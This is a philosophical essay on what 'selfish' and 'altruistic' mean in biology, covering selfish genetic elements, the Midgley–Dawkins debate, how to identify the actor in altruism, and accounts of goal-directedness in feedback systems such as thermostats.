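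These deaths help to explain why the t-haplotype has not taken over. According to Presgraves and colleagues, the share of mice carrying it ranges from none to about 30 per cent, depending on the population. Lewontin thought that selection among populations also helps to limit its spread. Some versions sterilise males with two copies, so a small population may end up with no fertile males and die out.

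A biased gene can also destroy the population it depends on. Ågren and Clark describe Hamilton's model of a Y chromosome that gets into nearly all of a male's successful sperm, so that he has almost only sons. The chromosome spreads at the expense of the X until there are too few females to keep the population going. It is selfish by effect at every step, even though its spread eventually eliminates all copies of it.

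Most organisms nevertheless appear well adapted. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) offers an explanation based on mathematical models. Genes elsewhere in the genome gain nothing from the biased transmission but share the carrier's losses, so a variant that suppresses the bias can spread. The more an element harms its carriers, the more likely suppression becomes and the faster the suppressor spreads.

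### Why the carrier need not be selfish

In the narrow use, a selfish gene often harms its carrier. A male mouse that carries the t-haplotype is not made selfish by the haplotype spreading at his expense, and he is harmed if he has fewer young as a result.

The broad use doesn't make the carrier selfish either, because a gene can spread by making its carrier help others. The previous section described a bird that gives up two chicks so that her full sister can raise five more. Suppose a rare gene causes this behaviour. Each of the bird's own chicks would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so the gene loses one copy on average. Her sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, so each of the sister's chicks has a one-in-four chance, and the five extra chicks carry 1.25 copies on average. The gene therefore makes an average net gain of a quarter of a copy, while the bird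 loses two offspring. It is correct to call the gene selfish and the bird altruistic, because the first description counts copies of the gene and the second counts the bird's offspring.

Dawkins opened his argument by comparing genes to Chicago gangsters. Both had survived in a competitive world, and we could infer something about their qualities from that. Midgley took him to be calling people gangsters. Dawkins replied that the analogy was about genes, and that he doubted human emotions were fundamentally selfish.

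Selection does give some reason to expect selfish organisms. Boudry and Friederich point out that a tendency to preserve oneself and gather resources raises an animal's inclusive fitness in almost all circumstances. But this argument depends on which behaviour leaves more copies of a gene in a particular environment, not on the word "selfish". The result can be the opposite in a kennel, where breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience and kept aggressive ones from breeding. The genes for meekness are selfish in the broad sense because they spread, but the dogs that carry them are not selfish.

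Boudry and Friederich add that we could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as using floppy ears and soft fur to manipulate breeders. This would fit the broad use, but it would explain nothing, since we already know that people like such dogs. They think talk of selfish replicators is most useful where no intelligent being does the selecting.

### Selfish ideas

Dawkins extended the argument to culture by proposing the meme, a unit of cultural information that people copy from one another. A catchy tune may spread because people hum it, even if it annoys them. Boudry and Friederich think this perspective is especially helpful for superstitions, fads and other things that spread against people's interests. It is less helpful when people deliberately revise their traditions, because their own aims then explain most of the changes.

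A common objection is that people often do not copy ideas faithfully. Someone who retells a story usually remembers the gist, fills in the rest and may mix in parts of another story. After a few retellings, there may be no particular version left to count.

The damage depends on how fast versions change compared with how fast they spread. Suppose each person who knows a joke tells it to two others and then forgets it. If nine out of ten listeners remember it correctly, the number of people who know that version grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step. If only four out of ten do, the number shrinks by a fifth each time, however much people enjoy the joke. Written texts and short tunes may be copied accurately enough to keep spreading, but rumours often aren't.

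Culture can evolve by selection even when copying is unfaithful. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection needs no replicators, only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others in the parents' generation. Storytelling styles could evolve in this way even if no story survived intact. But Dawkins's case for selfish genes depends on genes persisting as copies, and a story that changes with every telling contains nothing comparable to call selfish.

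## Is it misleading to use the word without its motives?

Midgley thought that even a faithfully copied gene should not be called selfish. She argued the point with Dawkins and the moral philosopher J. L. Mackie in the journal *Philosophy* between 1978 and 1983. She and Dawkins both wrote angrily, and she later apologised for her tone but kept her objections.

The exchange began with *The Law of the Jungle* (Mackie, 1978), an admiring account of *The Selfish Gene*. Mackie set motives aside early on, asking what natural selection favours rather than what animals consciously aim at. Dawkins had called the gene the fundamental unit of self-interest, and Mackie offered a plainer phrase, "the primary beneficiary of natural selection".

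Mackie then turned to human morality, using Dawkins's model of birds that cannot reach the ticks on their own heads. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it. "Cheats" accept grooming and never return it. "Grudgers" groom any bird that has not cheated them. If there are enough grudgers at the start, the cheats exploit the suckers until the suckers die out, and then the cheats die out too. Mackie remarked that a grudger is rather like you and me, and that suckers resemble saints who repay evil with good. Since suckers help cheats to prosper, he thought the model seemed to support Nietzsche's complaint that moralities of the Christian type do harm. He added that the model's conclusions could not simply be applied to people.

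### Does the argument need genes with motives?

Midgley began her 1979 reply by saying that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. This is true in the everyday sense of "selfish", and neither Mackie nor Dawkins disagreed. Her more serious charge was that Dawkins called the gene's aims a metaphor and then drew conclusions that follow only if the metaphor is literally true.

Midgley argued that scientists have to drop a metaphor's unsuitable implications before they can reason with it. Biologists who talk about mechanisms in the body, for example, have dropped the implication that somebody invented them, and can't bring the inventor back later, even as a figure of speech. Everyone agrees that "selfish" must lose its implication of conscious motive when it is applied to genes. But without that implication, Midgley argued, Dawkins could not get from "genes are selfish" to "people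 are selfish".

We can test this charge by replacing "selfish" with Mackie's phrase and seeing which of Dawkins's conclusions still follow. His explanation of maternal care does, because it doesn't require genes to have motives. Infants are more likely to survive if their mothers look after them, and they tend to inherit the genes for that care, which therefore become common. But "We are born selfish" does not follow, because people may care about one another for each other's sake even if genes are the primary beneficiaries of selection. So Midgley was right about that sentence, but wrong to think that the book's whole argument depended on giving genes motives.

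The same distinction applies to the grooming birds. Midgley objected that social animals act out of affection, without keeping track of favours. She cited Jane Goodall, who observed that a chimpanzee will often follow the animal that has just attacked it and beg for a reassuring touch. Dawkins answered that exchanges of favours can evolve without calculation, or even memory in the ordinary sense. Some large fish let smaller fish clean parasites from their mouths and then swim away. Each cleaner stays in its own territory, where the large fish can find it again. A large fish that ate its cleaner would have to look for another, so selection can favour sparing the cleaner even if neither fish remembers the other or calculates the benefit as a biologist would.

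This is a good defence of the theory, but it does not justify comparing suckers to saints. A sucker grooms every bird alike. Midgley pointed out that Socrates and Jesus were giving advice about enemies, not telling people to be equally helpful to everybody. Mackie had excluded motives from the biology, but "sucker" and "grudger" are names for kinds of people, and he went on to use them that way. Midgley later conceded that Mackie had drawn only modest conclusions.

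### Can a writer simply redefine the word?

Mackie and Dawkins replied in the same 1981 issue of the journal, Mackie with *Genes and Egoism* and Dawkins with *In Defence of Selfish Genes*. Dawkins mainly answered that biologists define selfishness and altruism by their effects, and that philosophers especially should know that technical writers redefine words.

His example was an oak tree, which he assumed has no emotions and cannot calculate. He would still call it altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for itself and so spared the saplings around it from harmful shade. A biologist could work out when selection would favour such a tree, for instance if the saplings were its close relatives. The calculation is the same as for the bird that gives up two chicks to help her sister, and it does not require the oak to have feelings for its relatives.

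Dawkins said that a critic was free to dislike his definition, but could not reasonably substitute her own and then call his statement nonsense. He asked why Midgley had not also told physicists that fundamental particles cannot have charm, their name for a property of certain quarks.

This is enough to answer Midgley's opening sentence, and it also deals with one of her examples. Midgley compared genes to travellers who had separately crossed a desert, where Dawkins had compared them to gangsters. Some travellers might unknowingly have used up supplies that would have saved other people's lives. Their survival would be evidence that they were strong, but not evidence of their characters. Dawkins could accept all of this. These travellers behaved selfishly by his definition, because they raised their own chances of survival and lowered other people's, and the definition does not concern character.

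Anyone who redefines a word has to keep to the new meaning. If a baker defines "fresh" as "baked this week", a six-day-old loaf is fresh, but the baker can't then promise that it will be soft because it is fresh. Similarly, Dawkins can call genes selfish under his definition, but that gives him no reason to expect people to be ungenerous.

Defining "selfish" does not settle what the words around it mean, either. Dawkins insisted that calling people robot vehicles, blindly programmed to preserve their genes, was not a metaphor, provided that certain key words had their biological meanings. Midgley replied in 1983 that he had discussed only "gene" and "selfish", and that "machine", "vehicle" and "programmed" needed more attention. She wrote that only a conscious agent can literally program something. Her own account of metaphor suggests an answer. If biologists could use "mechanism" without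 implying an inventor, they could also use "programmed" without implying a programmer, though they would then have to explain what the word still means.

### Midgley's test for technical terms

Midgley made a stronger case in her 1983 article. She acknowledged that a whole school of biologists used the word this way, and she no longer rested her argument on the claim that genes cannot be selfish. She argued that a good technical definition restricts a word to part of its normal meaning. The biologists' sense of "selfish" leaves out motive and so falls entirely outside the normal meaning. She asked why they had not chosen "self-replicating", "self-perpetuating" or "competitive".

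She also answered the example of charm. Physicists can use the word safely because its new meaning is so remote from the old one that nobody could confuse the two. But many statements about selfish genes also make sense if "selfish" has its everyday meaning, and they then sound like the familiar claim that everyone is really out for themselves.

These two points are not quite consistent. Midgley accepted the physicists' "charm" even though it fails the test she proposed, because their use is entirely outside the word's normal meaning. Her reason for accepting it suggests a better test, whether readers are likely to take a sentence in the old sense and draw false conclusions. "Charm" passes this test because readers don't expect a charm quark to have a pleasant personality.

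"Selfish" does badly on this second test because the biologists' sense and the everyday one overlap a great deal. A child who snatches another child's sandwich is usually selfish by motive and, if we measure the effect in food, by effect too. A child who tries to snatch it and fails is selfish only by motive, while one who eats it believing that nobody wanted it is selfish only by effect. Because the motive and the effect so often occur together, readers can easily assume the motive when a writer has described only the effect.

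Midgley's alternatives also have problems. "Self-replicating" does not imply that anyone loses, which is half of Dawkins's definition. "Competitive" does imply a rival, but Midgley had complained in 1979 that talk of competition suggests contentiousness, and that only quite advanced creatures can compete in the full sense. "Parasitic", which Orgel, Crick and Sapienza offered for DNA that spreads within genomes, implies harm to the host without implying malice, but it would not suit a gene that improves its carrier's eyesight. None of these words is the opposite of "altruistic", which also normally refers to motives. Biologists could have chosen a less misleading word for particular cases, but they had no obvious replacement for all of them.

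Midgley recommended that writers who keep the word avoid emotive phrases, especially before defining it, and keep adding near-synonyms that lead readers away from the everyday sense. Above all, she thought they should keep the word out of the title. *The Selfish Gene* uses the phrase "ruthless selfishness" on page 2, before giving the definition on page 4. She thought that no precaution would work in writing about human beings, because the word is then back on its "home ground" and readers can't help taking it in the familiar sense.

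Midgley also thought this language hid the biologists' most important discovery about behaviour. Selection can favour helping relatives, and animals that sought only their own safety would have died out once their young needed long care. She concluded that this refutes psychological egoism, the theory that people only pursue their own benefit.

That conclusion goes too far. The discovery counts against the idea that evolution must produce creatures concerned only with their own safety. But a psychological egoist could say that parents feed their children because they enjoy it, or because they want the crying to stop. The children survive in either case, so we cannot infer why parents feed them from the fact that selection favours it. Midgley inferred motives from effects here, which she had criticised Dawkins for doing.

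### Later judgements

Several later readers thought Midgley had misunderstood the book. Stangroom, in *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, argues that she ignored a clear definition and confused two levels of analysis, since selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. He quotes Andrew Brown, who is usually sympathetic to her but also concluded that she had misunderstood Dawkins. This is fair criticism of her 1979 article. Stangroom quotes her 1983 article for its apology and stated aims, but he does not answer its argument about technical terms.

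Stangroom's own wording gives that argument some support. After explaining that a gene which helps its rivals to its own detriment will eventually disappear, he says that all long-lived genes are selfish, "concerned only with their own survival". Being concerned is a state of mind, and he plainly doesn't believe that genes have one, since he says a few pages later that no reputable biologist thinks they have emotions. But he still used a phrase from the everyday sense of the word to explain the technical sense he was defending.

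Stangroom thinks much of the hostility to Dawkins comes from fear of social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary ideas to justify not helping the poor. He thinks this fear leads critics to read biologists with suspicion. Midgley had said something similar, but concluded that biologists have more reason to choose their words carefully if readers already expect biology to endorse ruthlessness.

Ahouse reread the articles some 25 years after the exchange and thought Midgley's first one stood up well. He thought Dawkins had conceded all her points, and found it odd that Dawkins ended by calling his central image the literal truth. It is hard to accept that Dawkins conceded everything, because he said outright that Midgley had no good point to make, and his reply about definitions is sound. But Ahouse is right that Dawkins admitted one of his terms had caused confusion. By 1981 Dawkins was recommending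 "replicator" in place of "gene", though he kept "selfish".

Dawkins later had doubts about the title *The Selfish Gene*. In his *Introduction to the 30th Anniversary Edition* he complained that many critics prefer to read a book "by title only", but he conceded that this title might mislead people who had not read the rest. Boing Boing's *Richard Dawkins wishes he'd named his "The Selfish Gene" book* (2016) reports that he would have preferred *The Immortal Gene*, which would have conveyed his point that genes last as copies while bodies die, but not that one gene spreads at another's expense.

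Geneticists were still writing about selfish genetic elements in 2026, although Midgley thought in 1983 that the biologists' usage was probably doomed, along with other attempts to describe behaviour without mentioning minds.

### The selfish elephant

Dawkins conceded in 1981 that a writer who calls an elephant selfish has to keep saying which sense they mean. He also suspected that biologists had overdone their behavioural definitions of words such as "hunger" and "fear".

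Suppose an elephant keeps the rest of its herd away from a waterhole during a drought. A biologist who calls this selfish might mean that the elephant survives and others die, but a reader could reasonably think the biologist means that the elephant knew the others were thirsty and did not care. Counting the survivors would support the first claim, while the second would need evidence of what the elephant noticed and wanted. If the biologist called an oak selfish, this misunderstanding would be unlikely, because few readers would attribute indifference to a tree.

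Calling human genes selfish can mislead, because they are parts of people, who do have motives, and a reader can easily transfer the word from the gene to the person. Dawkins expected the word to be as safe for genes as for oaks, but he made this transfer himself when he wrote that we are born selfish. The word is much less likely to mislead when applied to a gene in an oak, because neither the gene nor the tree could plausibly have selfish motives.

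If someone calls the company that emptied its tank into the river selfish, readers may take this as an accusation against its managers, some of whom may have argued for paying the contractor. The pricing program is more like the elephant, because philosophers disagree about whether such a program has preferences, and it writes out its plans in ordinary sentences. A writer who calls a beech selfish can define the word once, but one who uses it of the program or the firm needs to keep saying whether they mean its effects or its motives and, for the firm, whose motives.

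## Does a definition by effects still assume an agent?

Dawkins's defence of "selfish" depended on the claim that biologists define the word by effects, without reference to minds. In *What, If Anything, Is Biological Altruism?*, the philosophers Topaz Halperin and Arnon Levy argue that such definitions still rely on an idea taken from human action. When one organism ends up with more offspring and another with fewer, the numbers are the same whether the second gave something away or the first took it. A biologist has to decide which organism acted before calling the interaction altruistic or selfish, and Halperin and Levy doubt that biology offers a good way to decide.

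Most biologists would say it is usually obvious whether an animal is helping another or being exploited by it. When a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick, the cuckoo is exploiting the warbler, and when a sterile worker ant raises her mother's young, the worker is helping. Halperin and Levy ask what justifies treating the two cases differently, since in both, one animal does the work and another has the offspring.

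### Accidents and parasites

In *The Philosophy of Social Evolution Part 1*, Birch (2017) defines altruism in roughly the usual way, by its effects on reproduction. A deer that falls into a pit meets this definition. It dies, a wolf gets an easy meal, and the other deer may be safer that day, but nobody calls it an altruist. The definition also leaves out some behaviour that biologists call altruistic, such as worker ants building a nest that a storm then washes away, because their work hasn't helped the queen.

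Counting average effects would deal with rare falls and storms, but not with routine losses. Gulls and herons eat most sea turtle hatchlings before they reach the water. This benefits the birds and harms the hatchlings, but it doesn't make the hatchlings altruists.

The philosopher Jack Wilson proposed that altruistic behaviour must have the goal of benefiting another organism. He did not define "goal", but Halperin and Levy use the word in the thin sense that applies even to a thermostat. In this sense, worker ants have the goal of sheltering their colony because they adjust their building to do so, even if a storm stops them from succeeding. A deer may end up feeding wolves, but that isn't its goal, because it doesn't adjust its steps to bring that about.

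The warbler also meets Wilson's definition. It goes on feeding the cuckoo through changing conditions until the chick is grown, at the expense of its own young. Wilson accepted this result and explained that the warbler mistakes the chick for its own. Halperin and Levy answer with an insect that makes no such mistake. The drumming katydid, a kind of bush cricket, cannot swim and normally keeps away from ponds. Once infected by a parasitic hairworm, it jumps into the water and drowns, and the worm bursts out to breed. If the jump has a goal, it is to get the worm into water, so under Wilson's definition the parasite's victim is an altruist.

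Birch's fuller definition counts behaviour as altruistic if selection has recently maintained it because it helps others to reproduce, even though it reduces the actor's own reproduction. This excludes the deer, but Halperin and Levy think it still includes many hosts of parasites, because selection often maintains a host's vulnerability. Suppose worms kill 1 per cent of katydids before they breed, and a defence against worms would reduce every katydid's offspring by 2 per cent. Undefended katydids then leave 99 offspring for every 98 that defended ones leave, so the defence doesn't spread and the worms continue to benefit.

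This step in their argument is weak. Selection favours the undefended katydids because they put no resources into a defence, and it would do so even if the worms gained nothing. Birch's definition requires the benefit to others to be part of the reason the behaviour persists. Halperin and Levy would have a better case if they considered selection on the worms. Worms that drive katydids into water leave more offspring than worms that don't, so selection maintains the jump because it benefits the worm. If we treat the katydid as the actor, the jump meets Birch's definition. Birch could exclude it by counting only selection on the actor's own genes, since no katydid gene spreads by helping worms.

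Two other replies are less successful. West and colleagues argue that hosts are not altruists because their behaviour evolved in situations where it benefited them, such as warblers feeding their own chicks. But as far as anyone knows, jumping into ponds never benefited katydids. Biologists could also define altruism so that it applies only within a species. But theories of selection among relatives predict that altruism between species should not exist, and its rarity would no longer support those theories if the definition ruled it out.

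### Who controls a worker ant's sterility?

Worker ants and their queen belong to the same species, so neither of these replies applies to them. A sterile worker loses the offspring she might have had, and the queen has more offspring. Biologists usually treat the worker as the actor and call her an altruist, but the same facts would make the queen selfish if she were treated as the actor.

Perhaps the actor is whatever controls the outcome. The philosopher Samir Okasha contrasts an insect colony's swarming, which is something the colony does, with its being blown away by a hurricane, which is something that happens to it.

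By this test, many workers don't give up reproduction. In some species the queen or other workers release chemicals that keep a worker sterile even though her ovaries work. In others, temperature or food during development prevents working ovaries from forming. Some workers lay eggs, but their nestmates eat the eggs. Calling this acquiescence would equally justify saying that a katydid acquiesces in its infection.

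Birch suggested a more exact test, originally for the control that genes have over behaviour. A cause has fine-grained control over an effect if many different states of the cause would produce correspondingly different states of the effect. A volume dial has this kind of control, unlike an on-off switch. Halperin and Levy reply that queens and workers evolved together, so both probably have it. A change in either the queen's chemical or the worker's receptor for it would alter the worker's response. They know of no direct measurements, but their reply is plausible. If they are right, though, the interaction seems to have two actors rather than none.

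### Why inclusive fitness does not identify the actor

Okasha's work suggests another answer, that the actor is the organism whose overall success the behaviour serves. A worker ant's sterility fits with her other traits if they all raise her inclusive fitness, which includes her effects on relatives. Jumping into a pond conflicts with the katydid's other traits but serves the worm. By this test, the ant seems to count as the actor in her own behaviour, while the katydid does not.

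Halperin and Levy object that the reasoning is circular, because biologists calculate inclusive fitness by crediting each effect to the individual that caused it. Suppose a well-fed vampire bat feeds a hungry one. If the donor is the actor, the hungry bat's extra offspring count towards the donor's inclusive fitness, multiplied by relatedness. If the hungry bat is the actor, the donor's lost offspring count against the hungry bat's inclusive fitness. Including both effects in one calculation would count the same meal twice. So a biologist has to name the actor before calculating whose inclusive fitness the meal raises.

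Statistical methods don't remove this problem. Biologists can use breeding records to estimate whether carriers of a gene have fewer offspring than other animals and whether the carriers' partners have more. Halperin and Levy, adapting an example from Benjamin Allen and colleagues, describe two imaginary populations that produce identical estimates. In the first, carriers seek out other animals and share food with them, giving more to fellow carriers. In the second, every animal tries to steal, and carriers are better thieves but worse at guarding their own food. Carriers have fewer offspring and their partners have more in both populations, but we would call the carriers generous in the first and victims of theft in the second.

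An observer could tell whether these animals were sharing or stealing. Halperin and Levy think that question has no answer for many real interactions, because both sides shape what happens.

### Treating organisms and selection as agents

Biologists who still find it obvious that the ant gives and the cuckoo takes may be picturing animals as people who do things to one another. This is agential thinking, which Veit defines in *Agential thinking* (2021) as modelling an entity or process as choosing in order to achieve a goal.

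Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of treating something in evolution as an agent. A biologist can treat an evolved organism as the agent, such as by describing a cactus's spines as its strategy for surviving among animals that would eat it. A biologist can also treat natural selection as the agent, a "mother nature" who chooses the best traits and discards the rest. Okasha thinks treating organisms as agents is often useful, but he advises against treating selection as one because doing so suggests that evolution is directed towards ever fitter organisms.

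A case from human genetics shows how that picture can mislead. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name, the biologist David Queller discusses a gene that affects red blood cells. People with two ordinary copies are vulnerable to malaria, people with two copies of a variant have sickle-cell disease, and people with one of each avoid both. An agent choosing the best for everyone would give each person one of each, but selection cannot do this, because when two such people have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two ordinary copies and a quarter inherit two copies of the variant.

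Okasha doesn't think cacti literally have strategies. In Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he describes much talk of agents in evolutionary biology as metaphorical and suggests that one test of such talk is whether it is scientifically useful. He sees no use in explaining a plant's growth by saying that it wants to be taller than its neighbour, because biologists already understand fairly well how plants respond to light. That seems right about how a beech grows, but comparing it with its competitors may still help to explain why beeches evolved to grow so tall.

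Other writers hold that organisms really are agents, and that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain their agency. *Biological agency* argues that this stronger idea is theoretically unsound and that current biology does not support it.

### When genes in one body conflict

Okasha thinks biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, the organism's own fitness. Genes that spread even though they reduce their carrier's fitness threaten this unity.

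One of Okasha's examples is a plant that makes no working pollen because of genes in its mitochondria, the structures that supply its cells with energy. Suppose an ordinary plant produces 10 seeds and its pollen fathers another 10. A plant without pollen can put more resources into seeds and produces 12. A gene in the cell nucleus passes to half of a plant's offspring, so it reaches 10 offspring of the ordinary plant and 6 of the plant without pollen. Mitochondria usually pass only through seeds, so their genes reach 10 offspring of the ordinary plant and 12 of the plant without pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production can therefore spread, even though it cuts the plant's total offspring from 20 to 12.

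A biologist who pictures this plant as one agent trying to have offspring can't explain why it makes no pollen. To explain that, the biologist has to treat the mitochondrial genes as having a goal of their own, or stop thinking in terms of agents and count gene copies. The same is true of a male mouse whose t-haplotype damages his sperm.

In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson objects that few organisms would qualify as agents if unity had to be complete. People have conflicting desires, and we still regard them as agents. But if unity comes in degrees, it is less clear when a biologist should stop treating the organism as the agent and start treating its genes as agents. In red fire ants, workers with two different versions of a gene called Gp-9 kill queens that have two copies of the same version, probably recognising them by smell. We can describe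 this as one version of the gene eliminating its rival, but Wilson doubts that we need that description when we can also say that the workers kill queens that differ from them.

This is a good objection to a strict rule, but a looser rule would still be useful. A biologist can treat the plant as an agent when explaining its roots and leaves, which help it reproduce, but not when explaining its missing pollen.

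A biologist who treats genes as agents still has to say what counts as one gene. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that the agent is a particular piece of DNA, not all the copies of one version of a gene. Suppose two half-siblings have the same mother and unrelated fathers. A gene that one child inherited from its mother has a one-in-two chance of being in the other child too, whereas a gene from its father has almost none. The gene from the father therefore loses less if the child takes more than its share of the mother's care. But the same version of a gene can come from the mother in one child and from the father in another, so the conflict is between the particular copies inside a child, and "the gene's interest" is ambiguous until we say which copy we mean.

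### Does agential thinking help or mislead biologists?

Godfrey-Smith warned that people find it hard to stop thinking in terms of little agents with agendas, even when they know the agents are a metaphor. He used the phrase "Darwinian paranoia", borrowed from the biologist Richard Francis, for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. Veit supports the warning with a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box. The viewers attributed intentions to the shapes.

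The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who has long defended treating things as if they had beliefs and desires when this helps predict them, was unimpressed. He had expected Godfrey-Smith's book to contain a "parade of Bad Examples" of biologists misled by this way of thinking, and he found none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used such language himself, and thought that a Darwinian shouldn't look for a sharp line between real agents and things we merely treat as agents.

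In reply, Godfrey-Smith described a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some organisms carry a gene, A, that makes them release a substance that helps their neighbours. Others carry a different gene, B, with the same effect. No organism can survive with both. Suppose that carriers of A always meet carriers of B, while organisms with neither gene meet one another. If helping reduces the helper's offspring by one and increases the neighbour's by three, each helper gains two overall and the non-helpers gain none. Both genes spread, although A's help never reaches another carrier of A. Someone who assumed that altruism survives only if a selfish gene receives the benefits of its own help would wrongly expect A to disappear.

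A defender of agential thinking could answer that A and B are partners exchanging favours. Godfrey-Smith replied that calling them partners adds nothing true beyond the facts that they meet and each benefits the other. The example illustrates a mistake a biologist could make, but isn't evidence that any biologist has made it.

Veit tried to supply real cases. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can evolve a form that produces glue, which lets the cells build a mat at the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Cells that produce no glue then appear in the mat, share the oxygen and multiply until the mat collapses. Biologists called these cells cheats. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that they might also let the mat reproduce, because they can leave it before it collapses. In a 2014 experiment, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle used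 cheats became fitter than groups whose life cycle removed them. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends calling the two types "producers" and "non-producers", and Veit thinks that the word "cheat" had made Rainey's idea harder to see.

That may be true, but nobody knows whether biologists would have found the idea sooner with neutral words. Veit also acknowledges that the mistake may have been calling these cells cheats rather than thinking of them as agents. The case is better evidence against loaded names than against agential thinking in general, because a biologist who treated the whole mat as an agent and asked how it could reproduce might well have thought of Rainey's answer.

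The best argument for agential thinking is that it makes some problems easier. Queller asks whether selection will favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring and leaves a half-sibling with three fewer. An imagined agent that values relatives in proportion to their relatedness would gain 0.5 and lose 0.75, so the answer is no. Working out a full model of gene frequencies would take much longer.

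Gardner makes a similar case for predictions. Biologists often work out the best form of a trait and test whether real organisms vary as the calculation predicts. "Best" has no meaning until they say whose goal the trait serves and what that goal is. They can do this without believing that any trait is perfect or any gene has desires, just as a scientist can calculate with perfectly straight lines without believing that they exist.

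Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, responds that a method's popularity among biologists doesn't prove it useful. This is correct, but Queller's calculation is useful whether or not it is popular. However, the calculation doesn't answer Halperin and Levy, because the question already specifies whose gene causes the gain and the loss. Agential thinking helps a biologist reason about an actor's options once somebody has chosen the actor.

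### What survives if biologists choose the actor

Sometimes the choice of agent makes no difference to what biologists predict. Gardner gives the example of a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium. We can treat the cell as an agent that helps its genetically identical relatives, or the whole body as an agent that defends itself. The predictions are the same because the cell and the body have the same genetic interests. It does matter whether we treat a queen ant or her workers as the agent, because their genetic interests differ.

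Halperin and Levy see three options. Biologists could find a clear test for identifying the actor, give up the category of altruism, or keep it as a sometimes useful way of looking at an interaction. They are not optimistic about finding a test, and they suspect that treating the queen as a parasite on her workers can be as productive as treating the workers as altruists.

Much of the definition by effects still works even if the choice of actor is a matter of convention. A biologist can choose one party and compare one of its traits with an alternative, as Wild and West do when they change one individual's behaviour and leave everybody else's alone. Suppose one worker stays sterile when she detects the queen's chemical, while another ignores it and raises her own young. If the sterile worker has fewer offspring and the queen has more as a result, the worker's response is altruistic by effect.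 If a queen that releases the chemical has more offspring than one that doesn't, and her workers have fewer, releasing it is selfish by effect.

Both statements can be true because they describe different traits. The biologist can also apply Hamilton's rule to each trait and ask whether a gene for it would spread. If other workers would eat any eggs the worker laid, she loses nothing by staying sterile, and her response is not altruistic. None of these comparisons requires an ant to have intentions.

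Under a definition by effects, an interaction as a whole is no longer selfish or altruistic, because the label depends on which party we consider. The labels also move further from their everyday meanings. A slow-growing sapling under a beech gets less light than it would if it grew fast enough to shade the beech, and the beech gets more. Its slow growth is therefore altruistic by effect, though few people would call the sapling generous.

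Birch's condition gives a reason to withhold the word, if we count only selection on the sapling's own genes. The beech's gain is not why saplings grow slowly, whereas selection probably has favoured tall beeches because height lets them take light from their neighbours. A biologist can therefore use a tree's evolutionary history to separate what its growth is for from what is only a result of it, without supposing that trees intend anything. The pricing program did not evolve by natural selection, so anyone who wants to exclude accidental effects when calling it selfish needs another way to establish what its behaviour is for.

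## Can something have a goal without having a mind?

If a pricing program wanted profit, the purpose of its prices would be to make a profit. Philosophers and scientists have tried to explain the purpose of a system's behaviour without assuming that the system wants anything. Some look at how the system behaves, others at how it came to behave that way, and others at what guides it from outside.

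### Feedback and persistence

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They also wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which Pickering traces to this work in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as contact with a target. A clock does not qualify because, although somebody designed it for a purpose, its hands are not moving towards any final position. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is purposeful. Unlike the clock, it uses negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls its behaviour. If the torpedo points to the left of the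 ship, signals from the ship turn it to the right.

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel focused on the pattern of behaviour that such mechanisms produce. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes this pattern using two properties. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for a certain range of disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome.

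Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. Its thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and its heater can supply up to 2,000 watts. The room reaches 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or 17, so the system is plastic. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heater must supply an average of 1,500 watts to keep the room at 20. If the outside temperature falls to 2, the room starts to cool, the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, and the average rises to 1,800 watts. The system is therefore persistent, but only within limits. If it is 5 degrees below zero outside, keeping the room at 20 would take 2,500 watts, so the room settles at 15.

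On this account, the thermostat can have a goal without wanting anything. The designer's intentions do not determine the goal either. Tugby cites a later remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that somebody could build a weapon that was organised to kill innocent people, contrary to the builder's intentions.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is also plastic, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent, because it returns there if somebody nudges it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, quotes Nagel's admission that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would not distinguish anything.

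Nagel therefore required the variables that control the system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer unhitches the governor, its arms can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed, because the two are linked only by the engineer's connection and not by a law of nature. If the wire between the thermostat and the heater is cut, the heater can likewise be on or off at any room temperature. But the marble's position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back, and no connection can be removed to make the two independent.

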